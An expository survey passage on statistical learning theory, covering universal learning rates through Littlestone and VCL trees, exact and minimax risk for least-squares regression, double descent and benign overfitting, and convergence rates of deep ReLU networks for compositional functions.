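A game between a learner and an opponent determines whether a class has an exponential rate. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The opponent may do this only while some classifier in the class agrees with every label so far. A Littlestone tree is a complete plan for the opponent. It gives the first input and, for each possible label, the next input. With an infinite tree, the opponent can force a mistake in every round forever.

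On the real line, the opponent can name 0.5, then 0.25 if 0.5 was labeled positive or 0.75 if it was labeled negative, and keep halving the remaining interval. At every step, some threshold agrees with all the labels given, so the tree is infinite.

On the whole numbers, the opponent cannot keep forcing mistakes forever once a label is positive. If 50 is positive, the threshold is at most 50, so only finitely many thresholds remain possible. Suppose the learner predicts "negative" until it sees a positive number, then predicts "positive" only for numbers at least as large as the smallest positive one so far. After a first mistake at 50, this learner can make at most 50 more. The total number of mistakes is finite for every opponent, but no single bound holds for all opponents, because the first mistake could occur at an arbitrarily large number.

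Bousquet and colleagues turned such learners into methods with an exponential rate. Under any fixed distribution, there is a batch size at which the learner probably has zero error. Suppose 1,000 examples give it a 75% chance of zero error. With 100,000 examples, the method can train a classifier on each of 100 separate batches and take a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that half or more of the classifiers have nonzero error is at most 0.000004. Nobody knows the right batch size in advance, so the full method also has to choose it from the data.

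Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone (VCL) trees separate linear rates from arbitrarily slow ones. Each node in a VCL tree holds one input at the first level, two at the second, three at the third and so on, with a branch for every combination of labels. A class with an infinite VCL tree has arbitrarily slow rates. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree has a linear rate. Thresholds on the real line belong to the linear case, since they can't label two inputs in all four ways and so their VCL trees can't go past the first level.

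### Noisy labels, empirical risk minimisation and regression

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to distributions for which no classifier in the class is perfect. The rates describe how much the error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class. There are four possible rates, and the same trees determine which one applies to an infinite class. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) does the same for empirical risk minimisation, assuming that it breaks ties in the worst possible way.

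| Class | Best method, no noise | Best method, noise | Empirical risk minimisation, no noise | Empirical risk minimisation, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | exponential | nearly exponential | 1/n | faster than 1/√n |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | faster than 1/√n | 1/n | faster than 1/√n |
| Any subset of one finite group | exponential | nearly exponential | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

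"Faster than 1/√n" means that √n times the excess tends to zero on each distribution. The improvement may be tiny, because no single faster rate works for every distribution. "Nearly exponential" means that a rate such as e^(−n/ln n) is achievable but e^(−n) is not.

In the link filter example, every threshold that fits the data soon has zero error, but this requires a boundary between two labels, so it does not contradict the table. Suppose all mail is genuine, and a message has x links with probability 2^(−x) for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Empirical risk minimisation may set t just above the largest number of links in the data. At n = 1,000 it would wrongly flag about 0.07% of new messages on average, and this share falls only like 1/n. A filter that flags nothing until it has seen some spam would make no errors.

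*Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) studies an intermediate guarantee, in which the rate may depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on how the labels relate to them. An opponent must therefore choose the input distribution in advance but may change the labels as n grows. Such a guarantee would suit a user with plenty of unlabelled mail, who can learn how often each number of links occurs but not where the threshold lies.

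For regression, the possible learning rates depend on the loss. *Universal Rates for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some regressor in the class is perfect. If the loss counts a price estimate as wrong when it misses by more than a fixed amount, say £10,000, there are again three rates, up to logarithmic factors. Under absolute error, there are infinitely many. Attias and colleagues explain that a fixed cut-off makes regression resemble classification, while absolute error depends on mistakes of every size. Thresholds, treated as functions with values 0 and 1, keep their exponential and linear rates under absolute error. According to Høgsgaard and colleagues, earlier work on distribution-dependent rates for regression had not studied squared loss without a perfect regressor. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) uses conditions on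 trees to determine when consistency is possible for a wider range of losses.

### Observed learning curves

A measured learning curve normally comes from one data source, which is why Bousquet and colleagues prefer rates for a fixed distribution. They cite early experiments with small neural networks by Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*

Cohn and Tesauro trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units on two tasks. In the majority task, the inputs were 0s and 1s, and the answer was positive if more than half were 1s. In the other, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer was positive if their sum exceeded 25. They trained 20 networks at each of several sample sizes from 40 to 500 and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. They then fitted an exponential curve and a 1/n curve to each task's results. To judge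 each fit, they generated artificial data from the fitted curve, with similar noise, and checked how often the real data fitted better than the artificial data did.

| Task | Exponential curve | 1/n curve |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 40% | 6% |
| Sum of real numbers | 14% | 40% |

The exponential curve fit the majority task and the 1/n curve fit the real-valued task, even though both tasks had the same VC dimension. The real-valued results were within a small constant factor of a worst-case bound, so worst-case theory was not always too pessimistic.

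This matches the contrast between whole numbers and the real line, but the bound for finite classes does not explain the exponential curve at these sample sizes. There are 2⁵⁰ binary inputs, and some networks differ from the majority rule on only one of them. The smallest positive error is therefore about 10⁻¹⁵, and the bound |H|(1−ε)ⁿ remains vacuous until n is well above 10¹⁵. Other theories of the time predicted exponential curves if there was a gap just above zero in the errors that networks could have. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992) found no evidence of such a gap in the cases where the curve was exponential.

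Exponential curves also seem to require unusually favourable data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner who must meet each situation once to master it. After n encounters, the share not yet mastered falls like e^(−n/K) if K situations are equally likely, but follows a power law if a few situations are common and a long tail is rare. For example, if the k-th most common situation has probability proportional to 1/k², the share falls like 1/√n. In a similar model, *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) found that even exponentially decreasing probabilities give an error of order 1/n, as long as infinitely many items can occur.

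Many measured curves don't fit either pattern. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed evidence for both power laws and exponentials but concluded that no single model fits all learning curves. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of measured curves, includes some where error rises with more data, and disputes an earlier conclusion that such curves are rare. So a rate for a fixed distribution is the right kind of description for a measured curve, but an exponential rate would be a poor default guess.

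### Choosing a sample size in advance

For the link filter, a 95% chance of zero error takes 368 examples if p = 0.01, about 36,900 if p = 0.0001, and 3.7 million if p is one in a million. A user who knows only that the rate is exponential doesn't know how many examples to collect. A pilot sample does not solve the problem, because if it contains no message with three links, the user can't tell whether such messages are rare or never occur.

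After training, the user may be able to tell that the error is zero. Suppose some threshold is perfect, and the data include a genuine message with two links and a spam message with three. Only one threshold fits these data, so it must be the perfect one. On the real line, the gap between the two classes in the data never closes completely, so the user can never be certain that the error is zero.

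Noise makes the unknown constant more important. For a finite class, Hanneke and Moran bound the expected excess error by 2|H|e^(−γ²n/2), where γ is the difference in error between the best classifier and the next best. With 100 candidate thresholds and a γ of one percentage point, the bound is vacuous until n reaches about 106,000, and the user doesn't know γ either.

The PAC calculation avoids these unknowns by allowing a small error instead of none. With 368 examples, the link filter's error is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever p is. This still assumes that the data are i.i.d. and that some threshold is perfect. A held-out test requires only the i.i.d. assumption, and 299 new messages classified without an error support the same limit. But the test can be run only after training, whereas the PAC calculation gives the number of training examples to collect beforehand.

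## Least-squares regression with many variables

For threshold classifiers, the theory gives bounds and rates for the error but rarely its exact value. Least-squares regression with Gaussian inputs, by contrast, has an exact formula for its expected error at every sample size. Two asymptotic formulas approximate this error, and one is already accurate with 20 examples.

Suppose a flat's price is a weighted sum of d variables plus noise, y = β·x + ε, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ² for every input. The Bayes risk under squared loss is then σ², and the excess risk is the average squared difference between the estimated and true weighted sums. Least squares is empirical risk minimisation over all choices of weights.

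### The exact risk

Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X. Least squares returns

$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y=\beta+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon.$$

Rescaling or mixing the variables does not change the predictions, so we can take the d variables to be independent standard normals. The excess risk is then ‖β̂−β‖², and its average over the noise is σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

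The j-th diagonal entry is 1/L², where L is the length of the part of column j that no combination of the other d−1 columns can reproduce. Column j contains n independent standard normals, and removing d−1 directions leaves n−d+1. L² therefore has a chi-squared distribution with n−d+1 degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/L² is 1/(n−d−1). Adding up the d entries gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat\beta)-\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\qquad(n>d+1).$$

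With only d or d+1 examples, the average is infinite, because some training sets have columns that are almost linearly dependent.

### Two limits of one formula

As n grows with d fixed, the excess risk behaves like σ²d/n (the classical limit). If d/n instead tends to some γ < 1, the excess risk tends to σ²γ/(1−γ) (the proportional limit). With σ² = 1 and d = 100, the three formulas give:

| Examples n | Exact | Classical limit | Proportional limit |
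|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.98 | 50 |

If γ is set to d/n, the proportional formula becomes σ²d/(n−d), while the exact formula has n−d−1 in the denominator. The relative error therefore depends on n−d rather than n. With 20 examples and 5 variables, the proportional formula is 7% too low (0.333σ² instead of 0.357σ²), while with 10,000 examples and 9,990 variables it is 10% too low. An asymptotic formula can therefore be accurate at a small sample size if the right quantities, here n and d, grow together in the limit.

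Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, ask which limit a statistician should use with 1,000 examples and 50 variables, since a single pair (n, d) does not belong to any particular sequence. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the classical formula gives 0.0500, the proportional formula 0.0526 and the exact formula 0.0527. The proportional formula is the safer choice here because it also reduces to the classical one when d/n is small. Cheng and Montanari still call the proportional limit somewhat unnatural, because the data distribution has to change as n grows, whereas statisticians usually think of it as fixed.

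### The smallest possible worst-case risk

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that no method improves on least squares in the worst case over all vectors β when the input distribution and noise variance are fixed. This holds for every n ≥ d and every input distribution that gives zero probability to each hyperplane through the origin.

The proof compares least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the average squared training error of the weights b. The error of least squares, β̂−β, does not depend on β, so its worst-case risk over β equals its average risk. If β is drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance, ridge regression with a suitable λ has the lowest average risk, and every method's worst-case risk is at least this average. As the variance of β grows, this λ shrinks to zero and the lowest average risk rises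 to that of least squares.

Mourtada also derived a lower bound for all input distributions. Add the new input to the n training inputs and let ℓ be its leverage, the amount by which its own fitted value would move if its outcome rose by 1. The excess risk of least squares is σ² times the average of ℓ/(1−ℓ). The leverages of the n+1 points add up to d, so each has an average of d/(n+1), and since ℓ/(1−ℓ) is a convex function of ℓ, the excess risk is at least

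$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d+1}.$$

With n = 200 and d = 100 this is 0.99, against 1.01 for Gaussian inputs, which are therefore almost the easiest inputs possible.

No corresponding upper bound holds for all inputs. Suppose one variable records whether a flat has a sauna, and 1% of flats do. The probability that a sample contains no flat with a sauna is 13% for 200 flats and 0.004% for 1,000. Such a sample gives no information about the sauna's weight, which could be arbitrarily large, so the minimax risk is infinite at every n. For any fixed β, however, a typical large sample gives an error close to σ²d/n.

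To get a finite bound, Mourtada assumes that the standardised input falls within distance t of any given hyperplane through the origin with probability at most (Ct)^a, for some C ≥ 1 and a ≤ 1. The excess risk is then at most 6C⁴e^(1+9/a)·σ²d/n. This bound has the right rate, but its explicit constant is at least 132,000. With a further condition on the fourth moments of the inputs, the leading constant falls to 1 as d/n tends to zero.

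### The Cramér–Rao and Hájek–Le Cam bounds

The Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower bound from the 1940s, long predates this exact result. It applies to unbiased estimators, whose average equals the true parameter whatever its value. Their variance is at least the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data changes with the parameter. For regression with Gaussian noise and given inputs, the information is XᵀX/σ². The covariance matrix of any unbiased estimate of β is therefore at least σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which is the covariance of the least-squares estimate. Averaging over Gaussian inputs gives σ²d/(n−d−1) again.

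This bound holds at every n but not for biased estimators, which can do much better. Ridge regression is biased because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies the proportional limit for uncorrelated variables of equal variance, where the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/‖β‖². With n = 200, d = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1, its formula gives an excess risk of 0.41, compared with 1.01 for least squares. This does not contradict Mourtada's theorem, because the same ridge penalty does badly when β is large.

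The two limits give the same penalty but different risks for least squares. Multiplied by n, the penalty is dσ²/‖β‖², which does not depend on n. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) keeps the number of variables fixed and derives the same formula, with a prior mean or a maximum of ‖β‖² in place of the unknown true value.

Taking the limit at each fixed parameter is not enough to establish a lower bound for all estimators. Joseph Hodges showed this with an estimator of the mean θ of n normal observations with variance 1. His estimator equals the sample average, unless the average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it equals zero. As n grows, it becomes as accurate as the sample average at every fixed nonzero θ, and it is far more accurate at θ = 0. But with n = 10,000 and θ = 0.1, it equals zero half the time, and its mean squared error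 is about 50 times that of the sample average. For larger n, there are still values of θ where it does much worse than the sample average, but they are closer to zero.

The Hájek–Le Cam local asymptotic minimax theorem deals with this by taking the worst case over a neighbourhood that shrinks as n grows. For regression with Gaussian noise, every sequence of estimators and every β₀ satisfy

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\|\beta-\beta_0\|\le c/\sqrt n} n\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat\beta_n)-\sigma^2\big)\ \ge\ \sigma^2 d.$$

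The neighbourhood has radius c/√n because n examples are not enough to reliably distinguish parameters closer together than about 1/√n. The theorem makes no assumption about bias, but it holds only in the limit as n grows with d fixed.

| Lower bound | Estimators covered | Sample sizes | Value for n = 200, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–Rao | unbiased only | every n | 1.01 |
| Hájek–Le Cam | all, worst case near any one β | limit only | 0.50, if used as an approximation |
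| Mourtada | all, worst case over every β | every n | 1.01 |

Mourtada's result is the most useful of the three for linear regression, but the older two apply to any sufficiently smooth parametric model, including many whose exact risk is unknown.

### More variables than examples

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm ‖b‖, which is also the limit of the ridge regression solution as the penalty tends to zero. Gradient descent on the training error converges to this vector if started from zero.

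For uncorrelated variables with variance 1, Hastie and colleagues give the limiting excess risk as

$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] \|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The first term for γ > 1 is a bias. The fitted weights always lie in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span, which on average contains a share n/d of the squared length of β, and the rest is lost. The second term comes from the noise. With Gaussian inputs its exact average is σ²n/(d−n−1), by the earlier argument with n and d exchanged. For n = 200, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5:

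| Variables d | Exact average | Limit formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 180 | 9.47 | 9.00 |
| 200 | infinite | infinite |
| 220 | 10.98 | 10.45 |
| 362 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

The peak occurs where there are just enough variables for a perfect fit. The training inputs then hardly vary along some directions, so the weights along those directions must be very large to reproduce the noise. With more variables, the fit can spread the noise over many small weights. The error therefore falls again beyond d = n, and this second fall is called double descent. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors had earlier described it in neural networks and random forests.

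The error in this table is lowest in the top row, so the second descent is no reason to add variables. With very many variables the error approaches 5, the error from always predicting zero. The table assumes that the model includes every relevant variable, however small d is, but in practice a larger model usually captures more of the signal. Hastie and colleagues also studied a case where the d observed variables carry a share 1−(1+d/n)^(−a) of a fixed total signal. With a = 2, n = 200 and the same signal and noise, their formula gives an error that falls to a minimum of 4.59 at about 40 variables, rises to infinity at 200 and falls to a lower minimum of 4.09 at about 560.

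Much of the double descent comes from fitting without a penalty. In the same example, ridge regression with the best penalty has an excess risk of 3.24 at d = 200, where the minimum-norm fit fails. For uncorrelated variables, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower risk than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio d/n. Leave-one-out cross-validation can choose the penalty without knowledge of β or σ², and Hastie and colleagues proved that this gives the same limiting risk as the best penalty.

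A ridge penalty also protects against unlucky training sets. According to *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026), the probability that the minimum-norm fit's risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount decays exponentially, with an exponent of order n log n. With a fixed ridge penalty, the exponent is of order n², because a single direction in which the training inputs barely vary can no longer raise the risk by much.

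### When a perfect fit is harmless

The results change when the variables have very different variances. Suppose ten important variables have variance 1 and a million junk variables have variance 0.00001 each, with n = 200 and σ² = 1. Suppose also that β has squared length 5 and is nonzero only on the important variables. The minimum-norm fit reproduces every noisy price in the training data, yet its excess risk is only about 0.06, compared with 0.053 for least squares on the ten important variables alone.

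The junk variables add about 10 to the squared length of every training input and almost nothing to the inner products between different inputs. The fit therefore gives the important variables almost the same weights as ridge regression with a penalty of 10/200 = 0.05. Most of the noise goes into the weights of the junk variables, which hardly affect predictions for new flats.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when this happens. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the inputs (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), and define two effective ranks of the directions after the first k:

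$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those have equal variances, and are smaller otherwise. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k\* is less than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

$$c\,\|\beta\|^2 s_1\max\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\ \tfrac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big\}+c\,\ln(1/\delta)\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

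Here k\*/n is roughly the cost of estimating the first k\* weights by least squares, and n/R is the cost of storing the noise in the rest. A matching lower bound contains the same two terms, so overfitting is harmless only if both are small. (The theorem requires the noise to have light tails, and the inputs to be a linear transformation of independent variables with light tails.)

These non-asymptotic conditions cover any covariance matrix and number of variables, whereas the formula of Hastie and colleagues applies only when d and n are of similar size. But the constants b and c have no stated values. In the example with a million junk variables, k\* is 10 if b is at most 5,000, and the two noise terms add up to 0.0502. The first part of the bound is much looser, at 1.6 even if c is 1. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) restates a later bound by Alexander Tsigler and Peter Bartlett,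 which in this example is another unspecified constant times 0.063. Without the constant, that is very close to the true risk.

If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, overfitting is harmless only for very particular variances. Bartlett and colleagues considered s_k proportional to k^(−α)·ln^(−β)(k+1), where α and β are now exponents. The conditions hold in the limit only if α = 1 and β > 1, so the variances must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Cheng and Montanari's formula gives the added risk at realistic sample sizes. With α = 2, the noise adds about σ² to the risk however large n is. With α = 1 and β = 2, it adds about σ²/ln n, which is 14% of σ² at a thousand examples and 7% at a million. This added risk vanishes in the limit, but halving it requires squaring the sample size.

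A wider range of variances allows harmless overfitting if the number of variables grows faster than n, as in the junk-variable example. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies perfect fits that minimise other norms, and reports that harmless overfitting can also depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian, even for the well-studied fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

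### Error terms for the limit formulas

Several recent theorems add an explicit error term to a limit formula, which gives it a stated accuracy at each n. Cheng and Montanari's version covers ridge regression with any number of variables. For a penalty λ, first solve for an effective penalty μ:

$$n\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\Big)=\sum_i\frac{s_i}{s_i+\mu}.$$

With T = Σ sᵢ²/(sᵢ+μ)² and βᵢ for the component of β along direction i, the predicted excess risk is

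$$\frac{\mu^2\sum_i \beta_i^2 s_i/(s_i+\mu)^2+\sigma^2\,T/n}{1-T/n}.$$

In the junk-variable example, λ is zero but μ is 0.052, and the formula gives the excess risk of 0.06 quoted above. When the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula reduces to that of Hastie and colleagues.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a similar result for random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values. Training such a network amounts to ridge regression on the hidden units. The table shows the error terms in several of these theorems at n = 1,000, with every unspecified constant set to 1 and arbitrarily small exponents set to zero.

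| Theorem | Error term | Value at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues, minimum norm | n^(−1/7), absolute | 0.37 |
| Cheng and Montanari, least squares with d < n | n^(−1/5), relative | 0.25 |
| Cheng and Montanari, minimum norm, bias | n^(−1/28), relative | 0.78 |
| Cheng and Montanari, ridge, variance | (ln n)⁸/n, relative | 5,200 |
| Defilippis and colleagues, random features | (ln n)^(7/2)/√n, relative | 27 |

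All rows except the last assume that d and n are of similar size. The last row omits a second term that depends on the number of features. A relative error is generally more useful than an absolute one because it remains informative when the risk is close to zero. But the ridge result has a relative error above 100% until n is about 2 × 10¹¹, and the random-feature result until n is about 2 × 10⁹, so strictly speaking, neither theorem guarantees the formula's accuracy at the sample sizes most people have.

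The formulas are much more accurate than these error terms suggest. For least squares with 1,000 examples and 50 variables, the proportional formula is within about 0.1% of the exact average. Cheng and Montanari simulated the minimum-norm fit with two patterns of variances, running 20 trials at each sample size, and found that their predictions seemed accurate even outside the conditions of their theorem. Defilippis and colleagues report excellent agreement between their formula and simulations using 500 synthetic examples and 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST. The error terms therefore reflect current proof techniques more than the accuracy of the formulas, and the numerical checks are better evidence of accuracy at small n, at least for data like those tested.

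These results also depend on their assumptions. Hastie and colleagues require d/n to stay away from 1 and the inputs to be linear transformations of independent variables. Mourtada notes that the proportional limit relies on this independence and can change without it. For least squares, dependence can only raise the limiting error, because σ²d/(n−d+1) is a lower bound for every input distribution. Defilippis and colleagues assume that certain sums over the features stay close to their averages, and acknowledge that many nonlinear models do not satisfy this. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) has an error term proportional to 1/(λ⁴√n), which is large when the penalty λ is small. If the constant is 1 and λ = 0.1, this term exceeds 1 until n reaches 100 million.

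The random-feature formula can also help choose the size of a model. If the k-th eigenvalue of the features falls like 1/k² and the target's k-th coefficient like k^(−3/2), the best possible rate for the excess risk is n^(−2/3). Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco had proved that about n^(2/3) features are enough to reach this rate, but Defilippis and colleagues showed that the minimum is about n^(1/3). For a million examples, that is 100 features instead of 10,000, up to constants. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the formula to a student model that learns from the predictions of another random-feature model.

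Using any of these formulas requires knowing the noise variance, the variances sᵢ and the components of β, all of which are normally unknown. The formulas are therefore more useful for understanding how the error depends on n and d than for certifying a particular fit. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) gives upper bounds on the expected risk of ridge regression instead of approximations, but the bounds also depend on properties of the data distribution.

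## Deep networks and the best possible convergence rate

The formulas for least squares assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. Neural networks can fit much more general functions, but the theory for them mostly gives convergence rates instead of exact errors. In 1982 Charles Stone found the best possible rate for smooth functions. This rate is so slow with many variables that smoothness alone can't explain why deep networks predict well. Later theorems show that if the function is also a chain of simpler functions, certain deep networks come close to the best possible rate for such functions.

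### Stone's rate

Suppose Y = f₀(X) + ε, where X lies in the d-dimensional unit cube and ε is normal noise with variance σ². The excess risk of an estimate is its average squared distance from f₀. Roughly speaking, f₀ has smoothness β if its derivatives up to order β exist and stay below a fixed bound. (Fractional values of β are possible, and Lipschitz functions have smoothness 1.) The smallest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve is then of order

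$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

For functions with smoothness 2, the amount of data needed to halve the error depends on d as follows:

| Variables d | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| 100 | n^(−1/26) | 67 million times |

Schmidt-Hieber (2017) notes in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* that even the huge samples used to train networks are far too small to make up for such rates.

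### Why no method can do better

The proof of the lower bound replaces estimation with an easier task, identifying which of many similar functions produced the data. It divides the cube into m boxes of side h, and a fair coin toss for each box decides whether that box contains a small smooth bump. This gives 2^m possible targets. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) uses such a grid, with a list of 0s and 1s to specify which bumps are present.

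Any estimate of f₀ also gives a guess about each coin: "present" if the estimate in that box is closer to the bump than to zero. Let b be the integral of the squared bump, and suppose the inputs are uniform on the cube. A wrong guess means that the estimate is at least half as far from the truth as the bump is from zero, so the box adds at least b/4 to the squared error. Only the examples inside a box contain information about its coin, and even the best guess from them is wrong with probability at least Φ(−√(nb)/(2σ)). If b = σ²/n, this probability is Φ(−1/2), or 31%, so the expected excess risk is at least

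$$m\cdot\frac b4\cdot0.31\approx0.077\,\frac{\sigma^2m}{n}.$$

As with random labels, at least one pattern of bumps gives an error at least as large as this average. Each box adds at least 0.077σ²/n to the error, whatever the method, compared with about σ²/n for each weight in least squares.

Smoothness limits the number of boxes. A bump of width h can only have a height of order h^β, because a taller one would need larger derivatives. So b is of order h^(2β+d). Setting this equal to σ²/n makes h of order n^(−1/(2β+d)). The cube then holds about n^(d/(2β+d)) boxes, and dividing this number by n gives Stone's rate.

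For example, for functions of one variable with a slope of at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 12,000 training examples, the construction gives ten triangular bumps, each 0.1 wide and 0.05 high. About 1,200 examples fall in each box, but every method still misjudges at least 31% of the bumps on average. With 12 million examples there are 100 bumps, each a tenth as wide and a tenth as high, so the hardest functions change with n.

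### Functions made of small parts

Schmidt-Hieber assumes that f₀ is a composition g_q ∘ ⋯ ∘ g₀, in which each component of gᵢ depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness βᵢ. For example, a flat's price could depend on 100 variables through such a composition. One function might combine floor area and number of rooms into a score for space, and another might combine postcode and distance to a station into a score for location. Later functions would combine these scores two at a time, so seven levels are enough for all 100 variables.

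The best possible rate for such functions is

$$\varphi_n=\max_i\ n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad \beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1).$$

The slowest level therefore sets the rate. The product lowers a level's effective smoothness only if a later function is rougher than Lipschitz. For example, a final square root has smoothness 1/2 and magnifies small errors near zero, so it halves the effective smoothness of every earlier level.

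If every component has smoothness 2 and two inputs, φₙ is n^(−2/3). Halving the error then takes 2.8 times as much data, however many variables the price depends on. For a general function of 100 variables with the same smoothness, it takes 67 million times as much.

Schmidt-Hieber proved that sparse deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output the larger of their input and zero, nearly reach this rate. With L hidden layers, the excess risk is at most a constant times φₙL(log n)². The best choice of L is of order log n, which makes the bound of order φₙ(log n)³. No method can converge faster than φₙ if no component has more inputs than any earlier level has. To prove this, Schmidt-Hieber places the bumps in the slowest level and chooses the other functions to pass the bumps on.

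Schmidt-Hieber says the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof, but they matter at realistic sample sizes. If φₙ = n^(−2/3), halving φₙ(log n)³ takes about 11 times as much data starting from 1,000 examples, and 4.5 times as much starting from a million.

The upper bound comes from balancing two errors. A network with s nonzero weights has an estimation error of about s/n, apart from logarithms, much like s weights in least squares. To approximate a function of t variables with smoothness β to within a, a network needs about a^(−t/β) weights. The excess risk is therefore about

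$$a^2+\frac{a^{-t/\beta}}{n},$$

and the two terms are equal when a² = n^(−2β/(2β+t)). For a composition, a small network approximates each component and the full network chains them together, so the exponent depends on t and not on d. ReLU units make the chaining easier because they can pass a positive signal unchanged through extra layers.

Some other methods can't exploit this structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets of the form h(x₁ + ⋯ + x_d) and estimators that sum wavelets, which are fixed wave shapes confined to small regions. If h is Lipschitz and d = 10, halving the worst-case error takes at least 64 times as much data with wavelets and 2.8 times as much with networks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nearest neighbours, another local method, have a similar problem when there are many variables.

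### Sparsity and fully connected networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires networks in which most weights are zero. With seven levels of two-input functions, smoothness 2 and a million examples, the network must have at least 419 hidden layers. If the unstated constants are 1, each layer has about 100 units, and only about 1,400 of the network's roughly 4 million weights may be nonzero. Three or four nonzero weights per layer are too few for a network with 100 input variables, so the constants must be much larger than 1.

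Later theorems, including Tang's bound quoted earlier, cover fully connected networks. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) also removed the logarithms for one special case, Lipschitz functions of one variable and very deep networks. The best earlier bound had an extra factor of (log n)⁶, which is about 7 million for a million examples.

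Their method relies on covering numbers. The covering number N of a class is the size of the smallest list of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one on the list. The estimation error is then of order log(N)/n, as it would be for a choice among N candidates. For networks of width W and depth L with weights between −1 and 1, log N is of order V = W²L² log W, unless ε is extremely small. The best such network also approximates any of these Lipschitz functions to within a constant times 1/V. The excess risk is therefore of order

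$$\frac1{V^2}+\frac Vn,$$

and choosing V = n^(1/3) makes both terms n^(−2/3). This is exactly Stone's rate for β = 1 and d = 1.

Ou and Bölcskei also proved a lower bound on log N that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. But the constants in the two bounds, chosen to keep the proof simple, differ by a factor of nearly 3 billion. For W = L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bounds imply that log₂ N is at least 7 and at most 20 billion.

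### The remaining conditions

The right number of nonzero weights depends on each component's smoothness and number of inputs, which users rarely know. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that penalizing the number of nonzero weights might select it automatically, but leaves the proof to future work.

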